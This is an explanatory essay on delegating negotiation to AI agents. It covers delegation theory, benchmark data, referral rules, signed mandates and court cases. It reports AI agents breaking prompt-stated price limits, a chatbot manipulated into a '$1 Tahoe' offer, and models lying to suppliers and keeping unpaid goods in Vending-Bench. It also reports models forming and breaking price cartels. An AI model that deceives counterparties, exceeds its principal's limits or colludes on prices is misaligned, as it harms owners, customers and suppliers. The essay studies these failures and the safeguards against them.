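Economists study this choice as *delegation*. In *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984), Bengt Holmström described a principal whose agent knows more about each case but wants something slightly different. The principal can't reward the agent for good decisions, only choose in advance which decisions to permit. In *Optimal Delegation* (2008), Ricardo Alonso and Niko Matouschek worked out the best set of permitted decisions for a wide range of such problems.

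Suppose the shop's agent chooses a discount for each customer. The right discount, θ, can be anything from 0 (no discount) to 1 (the largest that any customer should get), and every value is equally likely. The agent has access to θ, but it is biased towards pleasing customers and aims for a discount of θ + b, where b = 0.2. If the largest right discount is $4 off the $20 list price, the agent aims to give each customer 80 cents too much. The owner's loss is the square of the gap between the actual discount and the right one, so an error twice as large is four times as bad.

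The owner could fix the discount at 0.5 for everybody, but this would ignore the agent's information, and the average loss would be 1/12, or about 0.083. If the agent has full discretion, its discount is always off by exactly 0.2, so the loss is 0.2² = 0.040.

A cap does better than either. If the agent may give at most c, it gives θ + b to every customer for whom θ is below c − b, and it gives c to everyone else. The average loss is

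L(c) = b²(c − b) + (b³ + (1 − c)³)/3

The first term comes from customers who get less than the cap, and the second from those who get exactly the cap. The slope of L is b² − (1 − c)², which is zero when c = 1 − b. The best cap is therefore 0.8, which reduces the loss to 0.029. This cap affects only customers whose right discount is between 0.6 and 1. The average right discount in that group is 0.8, so the cap is also the best single discount for them.

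In the shop, a cap of 0.8 limits the discount to $3.20, so the price is at least $16.80, even though a few customers should pay only $16. Some of them will leave, but the shop loses less from this than it would from excessive discounts to other customers. A more generous agent needs a tighter cap. At b = 0.5, the best cap is 0.5, and the agent gives everyone the maximum discount allowed, so the owner might as well use the fixed discount.

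So far the agent's estimate of the right discount has always been correct. Now suppose it is 0.2 too high half the time and 0.2 too low the other half. Because the agent also aims to give 0.2 more than its estimate, it gives either 0.4 too much or exactly the right amount. The best cap falls to 1 − √0.08, or about 0.72.

| Policy | Loss if the agent knows θ | Loss if it misreads θ by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
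| Fixed discount of 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Full discretion | 0.040 | 0.080 |
| Discretion up to 0.80 | 0.029 | 0.045 |
| Discretion up to 0.72 | 0.031 | 0.044 |

Misreading removes nearly all the advantage of full discretion over the fixed discount, but an agent with a cap still does much better than either. Setting the cap at 0.80 instead of 0.72 loses at most 0.002, so an owner who has only a rough idea of the agent's bias can still set a useful limit. The cap only cuts off the largest discounts and doesn't correct the misreading, so the agent still needs better information to get the other discounts right.

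In the model, every decision is a point on one known scale. A café's order for a year's supply doesn't fall on the scale of discounts, so a discount cap would not limit what the agent could promise the café.

### Limits that exist only in the prompt

The agent in this model cannot exceed its cap, but a language model can break an instruction in its prompt.

Zhu and colleagues measured how often this happens. They had nine models haggle over cars, electronics and property, with each model playing both buyer and seller against every other. They instructed buyers to accept only deals within their budget and sellers to accept nothing below cost. The table shows how often each model broke its instruction, across five budget levels.

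| Model | Bought above budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

These averages understate how often the agents overspent on tight budgets. No buyer went over budget when it could afford the retail price, so all the breaches came from the three tighter budgets. If the five budget levels count equally, o4-mini went over budget about 5% of the time at those three levels, and Qwen2.5-7B nearly 20%.

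GPT-4o read each conversation to determine whether the two sides had agreed and at what price, so some of the reported breaches may be its mistakes. The paper's text also puts GPT-3.5's budget breaches above 10%, but its table lists 6.25%.

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, the April 2026 benchmark, removes the first of these doubts. Its agents make and accept offers through function calls, so it is clear what they agreed to. Its prompts are also much stricter. They list the agent's reservation price under the heading "HARD_LIMITS", prohibit any deal that breaches it, and require the agent to calculate its gain before each decision.

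In a study of 15,000 negotiations among five models, each model broke its own limit less than 1% of the time when a good deal was possible. In a third of the negotiations, the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum, so the only right outcome was no deal. Buyers broke their limits in at most 0.4% of these negotiations, but some sellers broke theirs much more often.

| Seller | Sold below its limit, average over all buyers | Sold below its limit to o3 |
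|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.3% | 11.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 1.9% | 9.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| o3 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The averages in the first column cover five buyers, and for GPT-4.1 and both Gemini models they are exactly one-fifth of the rate against o3, so these three sellers must have kept to their limits in every negotiation with the other four buyers. GPT-4.1 sold below its limit in 23 of 200 negotiations with o3, which conceded more slowly than any other buyer. An owner who had tested GPT-4.1 only against the other four would have seen no breaches in 800 negotiations and might have concluded that the limit was safe.

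Reinforcement learning can make breaches more common. The researchers first taught Qwen3-8B to imitate good negotiations, which reduced its breaches as a seller against GPT-4.1 from 4% to 0.5% when no good deal existed. They then applied reinforcement learning, which raised the rate back to 4%. Against o3-mini, which the model had not met in training, the rate rose to 6.5%. The model appears to have learned to close deals because the reward for profit was zero for both a sensible refusal and a loss-making sale, but higher for a good sale. The larger Qwen3-14B stayed at or below 0.25% throughout.

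These models are all older than current ones, which may well break such limits less often. But the agents in the April benchmark already accepted offers through a function, and comparing each offer with the limit inside that function would have reduced every rate in the table to zero, regardless of the model or buyer.

A limit in the prompt can do harm even when the agent obeys it. Zhu and colleagues gave some buyers a budget 20% above the retail price. Several models told the seller their budget, although their instructions discouraged it, and then paid more than the retail price. A budget check in code would not have stopped these purchases, because they were within budget. Buyers with generous budgets also bargained less, and their average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller than that of buyers with tight budgets. A designer could keep the true limit in the code and give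 the model only a more ambitious target price. The model might then walk away from acceptable deals between the target and the limit, so the software would have to prompt it to keep negotiating.

### Price checks, research and supervisors

A price check in code is the most reliable protection against harmful acceptance, as long as it covers every way the agent can commit money. Suppose the shop's agent sells an item for $17, which is above the $16 minimum, and then grants a $5 refund. The shop has received $12 for an item that cost it $15. The check therefore has to apply to the net amount after refunds, credits and free extras. It also has to cover the order total, because small losses per item add up in a large order.

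A fixed limit blocks worthwhile deals whenever it is out of date, as when the manager really has approved half price. The software can also lose a sale by ending the negotiation as soon as the agent offers too low a price, even though the agent could have corrected the slip. It is better for the software to block the offer, tell the agent why, and let it try again. Code can also limit the length of a negotiation. Some of Zhu and colleagues' buyers kept asking for a lower price after the seller had named its final one, until they had used all 30 rounds.

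Compulsory research can correct misreadings that a cap doesn't. In the delegation example, an agent with a cap of 0.80 would reduce its average loss from 0.045 to 0.029 if it learned the right discount through research. Research can reduce both errors, since an agent that looks up a product may find that a strange offer is a bargain just as easily as a trap. The main drawback is delay, because the agent misses the gain if the customer doesn't wait. Anthropic counted compulsory checks of prices and delivery times among the most useful changes in Project Vend, which is encouraging but uncontrolled evidence, since much else changed as well. As with the onion contract, the agent also researches only the questions that someone has listed.

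A second model can review the first one's decisions, but this helps less if both make the same mistakes. Suppose the shop agent accepts 10 out of 100 harmful offers. A supervisor that is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the agent, would let through one of those ten. If the stories that persuade the agent also persuade the supervisor, it might let through eight. Either way, the supervisor will presumably also block some good deals, so one that makes the same mistakes as the agent can leave the shop worse off. Project Vend's supervising agent ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and approved far more requests for lenient treatment than it refused, which suggests that this problem occurs in practice.

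The owner could make the supervisor less likely to repeat the agent's errors by using a different developer's model for it, or by showing it only the terms of the deal and the shop's costs. A supervisor that never reads the customer's story can't be misled by it, but also can't recognise when a true story makes the deal worthwhile, so it avoids harmful deals partly by rejecting more good ones.

### A restricted set of terms

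The owner can also restrict what the agent may put in a contract. The agent can talk about anything, but it can commit the shop only by filling in fields such as product, quantity, price and delivery date. This prevents it from casually granting a year's right of return. But like a fixed rule, this restriction makes the agent miss gains from anything without a field, such as a restaurant voucher.

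One free-text field is enough to weaken the restriction. The April 2026 benchmark keeps binding offers separate from conversation, but its offer function includes a free-text "side offer" field, and its prompt encourages agents to explore bonuses and bundles. The benchmark calculates each side's gain from the price alone, so a seller that added free installation to every sale would score the same as one that sold at the same prices and added nothing.

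The checking program that Albayaydh and Zhao proposed for fixed message types restricts agents in a similar way. It returns messages that break a rule. If a message is only suspicious, such as an offer that is worse for the sender than its previous one, the program delivers it with a warning. It also keeps a record of everything.

They tested the system on two small models from Meta's Llama family. Two agents divided 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. One agent got 2 points for each unit of A and 1 for each unit of B, and the other had the opposite preferences. If each took all of its favourite good, they would earn 400 points together, while an even split of both goods would earn 300, or 75% of the maximum. Each condition had 30 negotiations, and the table covers only those that ended in a deal. The spread is the standard deviation, in percentage points.

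| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Spread | Llama 4 Scout, average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free conversation | 75.3% | 10.2 | 76.1% | 9.3 |
| Fixed message types | 75.8% | 15.2 | 83.5% | 6.6 |
| Fixed types with checks | 78.2% | 8.3 | 82.8% | 5.8 |

Fixed message types helped Llama 4 Scout find better deals, but Llama 3.1 8B hardly did better than an even split under any condition. The checks had no clear effect on either model's average result, but they made Llama 3.1 8B's results much more consistent, which would help a shop that worries about occasional terrible deals. Albayaydh and Zhao report the same benefit for Llama 4 Scout, but the change from 6.6 to 5.8 could easily be due to chance.

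The published rules don't cover reservation prices, so each principal still needs a check that the price is within its limit. Each principal's own software can do this because it already has that limit. A program that serves both sides could do it only if both revealed their limits to it.

Albayaydh and Zhao also ran an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value is always the best strategy. The right bidder won every time with both models, but Llama 4 Scout bid its exact value in all 30 auctions, while Llama 3.1 8B did so in only one. An owner who replaced one model with the other and looked only at who won would not notice that the agent now bid differently. In a third test, three agents had to agree on how to share five tasks. They succeeded in 1 of 24 attempts, and the researchers ran out of computing allowance before they could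 try the checks.

### When to ask a person

Referral handles offers that no field or limit covers, but it takes up the principal's time, and the customer may leave before the answer arrives. An agent should therefore ask the principal when deciding alone has a greater expected loss than asking and waiting.

Suppose an offer has a chance p of being good for the principal. Accepting gains G if it is good and loses L if it is bad. An agent that accepts risks an expected loss of (1 − p)L, and one that refuses gives up an expected gain of pG. A sensible agent that has to decide alone will choose the smaller of the two. Asking costs the principal c in time, and there is a chance q that the customer leaves first. If the principal always knows the right answer, the agent should ask when

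min((1 − p)L, pG) > c + q × pG

Suppose a customer orders forty items on the day before a holiday. Accepting the order gains the shop $60 if the owner is about to close for the week and loses it $90 otherwise. Asking the owner costs $2 of their time, and there is a 10% chance that the customer won't wait for an answer.

| Chance that the shop is closing | Expected loss from deciding alone | Expected cost of asking | Best action |
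|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1.20 (by refusing) | $2.12 | Refuse |
| 50% | $30.00 (by refusing) | $5.00 | Ask |
| 90% | $9.00 (by accepting) | $7.40 | Ask |
| 98% | $1.80 (by accepting) | $7.88 | Accept |

The customer's patience matters much more when the agent is inclined to accept. If there is a 50% chance that the shop is closing, the agent would refuse without asking, so it loses nothing if the customer leaves. Asking is worthwhile unless the customer is more than 93% likely to leave. At 90%, the agent would accept without asking, so it probably loses a $60 gain if the customer leaves, and asking is worthwhile only if the chance of that is below 13%.

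The rule also explains why an agent should rarely ask about small sums. A question that takes $2 worth of the owner's time is never justified by a dispute over the last dollar on one item. Counterparties can also exploit an agent that asks about every odd offer. A purchasing program that sends a thousand strange offers overnight would take up $2,000 worth of the owner's time, so the agent needs to limit how many questions one customer can cause.

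A more serious weakness is that the agent estimates p itself. An agent that is 98% sure but wrong will not ask the owner, and persuasive customers are the most likely to cause this mistake. The owner can reduce this risk by programming the software to refer some offers regardless of the agent's confidence. For example, it could refer every order for more than ten items, every contract lasting more than a month and every discount that depends on somebody's approval. These rules will interrupt the owner for some harmless offers and miss any dangerous offer that fits none of them.

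The agent can also sway the owner's answer, as Claude swayed the data analysts. To avoid this, the agent could state the terms, the costs and what information it lacks, without recommending anything.

There is little experimental evidence on referral. Agents in the April 2026 benchmark could make offers, look up market prices, wait or leave, but they could not consult their principals. The practical evidence is a few cases, such as the $5 MacBooks that a person refused to order for an Andon Labs agent. In 2025, Jiaxin Pei, one of Zhu's co-authors, recommended the much more cautious policy of using shopping agents only as an "information search tool", as quoted by Stanford HAI. This prevents the agent from accepting harmful offers because a person makes every decision, but it also gives up deals that are too small or too numerous for a person to handle.

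### Agents in corporate purchasing

Large companies have many such deals because they buy from thousands of suppliers and their staff have time to negotiate with only a few. Artificial Lawyer's *Anthropic's Project Deal* (2026) mentions Pactum, which supplies Walmart's agents, as a start-up that was already working on automated negotiation using early language-processing software.

*How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, 2022), a *Harvard Business Review* article co-written by a Walmart executive, describes Walmart's first trial. The trial, in Canada, involved suppliers of things that Walmart uses rather than resells, such as shopping carts. The software reached agreement with 64% of the suppliers, compared with a target of 20%, and saved Walmart an average of 1.5%.

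A 64% success rate doesn't measure how often the software made either error. Some suppliers that didn't reach a deal may have had nothing to offer that Walmart wanted, and others may have walked away from deals that would have benefited both sides. An average saving also doesn't show whether a few contracts had bad terms. The choice of suppliers probably limited the damage from both errors. If a negotiation over shopping carts fails, Walmart can presumably keep its existing terms or send a human buyer.

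PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that Walmart, the shipping company Maersk and the telecommunications company Vodafone now run AI negotiators at scale, with binding terms. It also reports that companies are still working out how much authority to give the software. The article is a trade publication's account rather than the companies' own, and it gives no figures for losses or missed deals.

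Microsoft and Bank of New York Mellon's own account of their bond trade is more informative, but their combination of advance limits, software controls and human approval would be far too slow for haggling over a $17 item. To show how well such combinations work in ordinary purchasing, a buyer would have to publish how many offers its agents referred to staff, how many the staff approved, and what happened to the suppliers who left.

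### Negotiating norms and signed mandates

Limits and referrals protect an agent's own principal, but AI developers also have to decide how an agent should treat the other side. According to the Financial Times' *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* (October 2026), Anthropic is seeking help with this from the legal profession. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?* summarises the report as saying that Anthropic wants to learn from law firms how lawyers represent clients in negotiations while respecting fair outcomes, and calls the result "negotiating norms". The information comes from unnamed people familiar with the company, which has not published any such norms.

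A norm of fairness towards the counterparty makes the agent deliberately more generous than its principal might like, which b represents in the delegation model. Project Swap, Anthropic's market for books, gives a rough idea of how much the principal loses. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) reports that half the agents were told to be ruthless, while the other half were also to make sure that everyone got a book they liked. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ruthless agents did only 0.02 better for their principals. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* puts the advantage of Opus over Haiku at 0.12, six times as much.

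By that score, the participants lost little to fairness, but the score depends on Claude's ranking of the books, which Anthropic found to be an imperfect guide to people's tastes. Their actual losses may have been larger or smaller. Swapping books is also an easy case for fairness because a trade can please both sides, but when a shop and a customer haggle over one price, every dollar the agent concedes comes from its principal.

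Anthropic has also considered having users sign a document that states the agent's task and the rules it must follow. NDTV Profit describes these documents as digitally signed. Colliander compares them to a power of attorney, and Clubic to the mandate in the French Civil Code, under which a representative may not exceed the powers it was given.

A signed mandate would help with claims of authority. If the manager has to sign every discount approval, the shop's software can check the signature instead of judging whether the customer's story is plausible. Forged company documents like those that fooled Claudius would fail the check, as long as the real signing key was safe. But a signature proves only who wrote the instructions. It doesn't make the model follow them or show what the owner would want in a case the document doesn't mention.

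Showing the whole mandate to the counterparty would also cost the shop money. A customer who reads "sell at $16 or more" has no reason to offer $17. If the shop instead let the customer's agent ask only whether a given price is within the mandate, the agent could still find the exact limit by always asking about the middle of the remaining range. With 1,401 possible prices from $16 to $30 in one-cent steps, this would take at most 11 questions. The shop would do better to confirm its agent's authority only once, after both sides have agreed on a price.

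## Who answers for an agent's deals

A signed mandate can show what the owner authorised, but it doesn't determine who bears the loss when an agent agrees to something else. Courts have mostly faced this question in cases about bargains so lopsided that one side must have made a mistake. Agents also receive offers that would make money for their owners but are illegal to accept.

### Ten bitcoins for one ether

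The trading firm B2C2 used a program to buy and sell on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. B2C2's owner, Maxime Boonen, wrote the code in June 2016. According to Quimbee's *B2C2 Ltd. v. Quoine Pte. Ltd*, he included "deep prices" to cover the firm's risks in an uncertain market and to make any trade at those prices worthwhile. The program used them when the exchange had too few other orders to calculate a normal price. It then offered ether, another cryptocurrency, at about 10 bitcoins each, roughly 250 times the April 2017 market rate of about 0.04.

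That month, Quoine overlooked some necessary changes to its systems. Its own quoting program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing orders, so the exchange nearly ran out of offers. The exchange's software then calculated that some customers who had borrowed ether no longer had enough collateral. It automatically bought ether for them at the best available price, which was B2C2's. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoins for 309 ether worth roughly 12 bitcoins. Nobody at either firm knew about the trades until afterwards. Quoine reversed them the next day, and B2C2 sued.

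Quoine argued that the trades were void because its customers had made a mistake. *Algorithmic Contracts*, a *Singapore Law Review* article, takes the rule on mistakes from an earlier case, *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com*. A contract is void if one party is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knows about the mistake. A court may also set the contract aside if the other party only ought to have known but behaved unconscionably. In the earlier case, an online shop listed printers worth S$3,854 at S$66, and six buyers ordered 1,606 of them. The buyers lost because they knew the price was an error.

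In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to apply this rule to two programs, neither of which could know anything. Four judges held Quoine liable for reversing the trades, according to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020). They reasoned that a deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input, does only what its programmer told it to do, so the relevant knowledge was that of the programmer, Boonen.

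WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* sets out the majority's test. The trades would fail if the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the program's offer, and if he had acted to take advantage of that mistake. The trial judge had considered only what the programmer, Boonen, knew when he wrote the software. The majority also counted what he learned up to the moment of each trade, so a programmer who discovers a fault in the exchange and leaves an absurd price in place can't rely on his earlier ignorance.

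Boonen had prepared for a market with few orders but had not foreseen this failure or planned to exploit it. The majority also thought the customers had misunderstood how the exchange would work, rather than the terms of the trades, so Quoine lost on both points.

The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have let Quoine undo the trades. His test was what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of them, and he concluded that such a trader would have realised at once from the price, 250 times the market rate, that something had gone badly wrong.

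The disagreement is over whether a firm may keep a gain made through a program that it could not have kept if it had traded in person. Mance's approach removes that advantage, but the majority's gives traders more certainty, because a firm that has already spent or resold what it bought doesn't have to worry that a judge will later find the price suspicious. Mance seems to have the better argument when the price is 250 times the market rate, but at twice the market rate it would be much harder to say what a reasonable trader would have thought.

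### A reply that nobody wrote

The majority's test works reasonably well for a shop with fixed rules. The designer chose to make the haggling formula accept any price above its next asking price, so a court can examine what the designer knew about customers who type $100 when they mean $10.

No single person is the author of a language model's reply. The developer trained the model, a software firm may have built the shop's chat service, and the owner wrote a few sentences of instructions. None of them knew about the $100 offer. If a court asked only what these people knew, it would almost always conclude that nobody knew of the mistake, and the customer would lose. This would happen even if the model had written in its private reasoning that the customer had probably added a zero by accident.

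A court could treat an owner's instructions to the agent as evidence of the owner's intentions. An owner who told the agent never to question a high price would look much more like someone taking advantage of mistakes than one who said nothing. But owners usually won't have given any instructions about high prices.

The model's own records may be more useful. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) addressed a similar question when it counted the lies that models told suppliers in a simulated vending business. It counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 paid its supplier $1.35 per soda, then thirteen steps later told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00. The competing supplier matched the false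 price.

A court could adopt a similar definition and treat an agent as knowing about a mistake if its reasoning mentions one. In the soda case, this approach would give the deceived supplier strong evidence of deliberate misrepresentation, a ground for cancelling a contract in many countries. However, a model's written reasoning does not always show why it acted, and the owner may not keep it. Mance's question about a reasonable trader avoids both problems because a judge can answer it from the terms and the market price alone.

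### Rules for unexpected actions

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafted a model law that directly addresses surprising behaviour by agents. The General Assembly adopted the resolution on it without a vote on December 4, 2024 (UN General Assembly, *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, 2024). Countries can copy or adapt a model law, but it binds nobody until a country enacts it.

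The law covers systems that can act without a person reviewing each action. UNCITRAL (2024) expressly includes systems that operate in a "non-deterministic manner", as language models usually do. An accompanying UNCITRAL paper acknowledges that it may be hard to explain what such a system did or to trace its output to any party's will.

UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* therefore separates responsibility for an action from the right to rely on it. Under Article 7, the parties can agree in advance how to attribute an automated system's actions. Otherwise, an action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose, so a shop can't disown a sale merely because software made it. Article 8 then deals with unexpected actions. The other party may not rely on an action if two conditions hold:

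1. The party responsible for the system could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The other party knew, or should have known, that the first party did not expect it.

Suppose the shop's agent sells the $20 item for $1 to a customer who has spent an hour persuading the agent that it is a charity. The customer would fail the second condition's test of innocence, so the owner could probably cancel the sale if the first condition also held. If the agent sold the item for $14, the owner might be equally surprised, but the customer would have no reason to know that, so the sale would stand and the owner would bear the $1 loss.

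The first condition becomes harder to satisfy as people learn what language models do. After widely reported cases in which customers talked shop agents into absurd prices, an owner who connects an agent to an order system without a price floor can hardly call the result unforeseeable. The rule could protect careful owners more than careless ones. It also doesn't resolve the problem in *Quoine* by itself. If the other party is another program, a court still has to decide what that party "should have known" and whose knowledge counts.

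Nearly every US state has enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. Section 14 allows an "electronic agent" to form a contract even if no person knew of its actions or reviewed them. Despite the name, US law generally treats such a program as a tool of the person using it, rather than as an agent who could be sued.

Section 10 covers errors a person makes while dealing with another party's program. The customer who typed $100 could get out of the deal if the program gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The customer would also have to notify the shop promptly, return the item or follow the shop's instructions for it, and not have benefited from it. The shop can avoid this uncertainty by having its agent ask the customer to confirm the amount.

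The section does not give a shop the same way to cancel when its own agent made the mistake. The shop would have to rely on the general law of mistake, which sometimes lets a party cancel if it was wrong about a basic assumption, did not accept the risk, and either the other side had reason to know of the mistake or enforcement would be grossly unfair. The California Supreme Court relied on unfairness in *Donovan v. RRL Corp.* (2001), after a newspaper's error led a dealer to advertise a used Jaguar at $25,995 instead of $37,995. The court let the dealer cancel, although the buyer did not know the price was wrong.

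A language model's overly generous deal may not count as a mistake in this sense. If Claudius has correct information about what a metal cube cost and gives it away because a customer asked nicely, it has made a bad decision with the right facts, and courts don't usually let people out of deals for that reason.

Newer rules don't yet settle the matter. The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers and scholars, adopted model rules in 2025 for digital assistants that make contracts for consumers. Its reporters are now drafting standard terms for automated deals between businesses, which Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, describe as a working draft that the institute has not approved. Such terms could help two firms whose purchasing programs trade every day, because the firms can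 agree beforehand who bears the loss from an absurd trade. They are less useful to a shop whose customer visits once and doesn't read the terms.

### A $1 Chevrolet and a bereavement fare

In December 2023, Chris Bakke tried out the chatbot on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California car dealer. He told it to agree with anything the customer said and to end every reply by calling it a legally binding offer, with "no takesies backsies". He then asked for a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe, which cost well over $50,000, for $1. The chatbot agreed and added the phrase. Bakke posted the exchange online, the dealer took the chatbot down, and nobody went to court.

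Bakke would probably have lost. Calling a reply "legally binding" doesn't make it so. Courts generally interpret an apparent offer or acceptance as a reasonable person in the other party's position would understand it. In *Leonard v. Pepsico* (1999), a New York federal court rejected Leonard's claim to a Harrier fighter jet that Pepsi had jokingly offered for seven million Pepsi points in a television advertisement. Bakke's position was weaker than Leonard's because he had dictated the words he would have had to rely on.

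In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. He bought tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back for about C$1,640, but the airline refused to refund the difference because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, meaning that it had carelessly given false information that Moffatt reasonably relied on. Air Canada argued that it couldn't be responsible for what its chatbot told him. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this a remarkable submission, since the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy, but Rivers saw no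 reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

Bakke knew the dealer didn't mean to sell a car for $1, while Moffatt had no reason to doubt a plausible refund policy. Moffatt also spent money because of the chatbot's answer, whereas Bakke lost nothing when the dealer refused. The Moffatt decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned false information rather than a deal the chatbot had negotiated. Even so, a shop should expect similar treatment when its agent invents a returns policy or a delivery date.

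Many harmful acceptances by shop agents fall between these cases. Suppose the shop's agent offers a customer the $20 item for $12 this week. Retailers often run 40% discounts, so the customer has no reason to suspect an error, and a private instruction to sell at $16 or more wouldn't protect the owner. A customer who got that price by falsely claiming that the manager had approved it would be in a much worse position, because the lie would have caused the agent's error.

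A California law, AB 316, has barred one version of Air Canada's defence since January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that it caused no harm or that someone else was partly at fault.

### Price agreements between vending machines

A false promise by an agent usually hurts its principal or the customer it is dealing with, but an agreement between sellers can profit all of them at the expense of customers who never see the offer. Andon Labs has repeatedly observed such agreements in Vending-Bench Arena, where several models run competing vending machines at the same location for a simulated year. The models can email each other, trade goods and send money.

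In the July 2026 run, the competitors were Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The machines stood on a busy tourist street in San Francisco. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that each agent used a human pseudonym, which hid its model from the others but not the fact that it was an AI system. The agents could complain to a simulated management, which accepted their messages but never intervened.

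GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the first agreement, under which nobody would sell drinks for less than $2.15 a bottle. Each bottle cost $1.50. Once the others had agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, so it matched Sol's price the next day. Sol then complained to the management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus 5 for breaking the agreement.

Such an agreement is fragile. Suppose 90 customers a day want a bottle and always choose the cheapest machine. If all three agents charge $2.15, each sells 30 bottles and earns 30 × $0.65 = $19.50. An agent that charges $2.14 sells all 90 and earns $57.60, which is $38.10 more. If the others match its price the next day, each agent earns $19.20, only 30 cents a day less than under the agreement. At that rate, the losses would take 127 days to cancel out the first day's gain. An agent therefore loses little by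 undercutting the others unless they respond with much lower prices.

| Model | Agreements broken | Average final balance, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | $7,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11 | $7,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 | $3,200 |

The balances come from TechFeed, and the counts of broken agreements come from Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Opus 5 broke by far the most agreements but came second, so the table is no evidence that cheating was a winning strategy.

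Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games, according to Andon Labs. It tried to divide the market by product type and agreed to minimum prices while planning to undercut them. It also became a wholesaler, offered rivals discounts if they kept to the retail prices it specified, and threatened a price war if they refused. At one point it identified price fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels. TechRepublic reports that it later moved towards similar coordination anyway.

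Models differ in how readily they collude on prices. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that the later model joined cartels less often but also made less money. In the five games covered by Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, only Claude Fable 5 initiated price collusion. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to collude, and GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 described one plan as "technically collusion, which is risky", noted that the payoff could be significant, and went ahead.

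In September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times in the Arena. It never colluded, and neither did its competitors, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games and averaged $10,530, against $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. An agent can evidently do well in the Arena without colluding, though GPT-6 Sol did lie to suppliers and keep goods it hadn't paid for.

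The most serious objection to these results is that the models may have treated the task as a game, so their behaviour may not show how they would act in real deals. Radio Royal's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Andon Labs' researchers as saying that the model had probably worked out that it was in a simulation. For the July run, Inc. Russia writes that the researchers acknowledged that the models knew, while Vending Times describes this as unclear. The instructions also pushed the models hard towards profit.

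Lukas Petersson, of Andon Labs, replies that people can generally tell a game from real life, but that nobody has shown the same for current models. Opus 5.5, unlike Opus 5, refused to collude in the same kind of simulation, which also suggests that knowing about the simulation can't be the whole explanation. But Opus 5.5 might have refused because it suspected that its honesty was being tested. A handful of games with different competitors can't separate these explanations or show how often any of the models would fix prices in a real street.

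### Illegal agreements and independent high prices

Ignoring penalties, refusing to join a profitable cartel is a missed gain as defined so far. Penalties can make joining a harmful acceptance. Suppose competition would lower the bottle's price to $1.75, but the owners of the three machines agree to charge $2.15 and each machine still sells 30 bottles a day. Each owner gains $12 a day, or $360 in a month, and customers overpay by $1,080 in total that month. US law lets a cartel's victims recover three times their loss, and one member may have to pay the full $3,240. Joining would then be profitable on average only if the chance of paying was below 360/3,240, or about 11%.

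A shop agent shouldn't make that calculation for real, because fixing prices is a crime in the United States, with fines of up to $100 million for companies and prison sentences of up to ten years for people. The agent should refuse for the same reason it should have refused the onion contract, even if it estimates nobody will find out.

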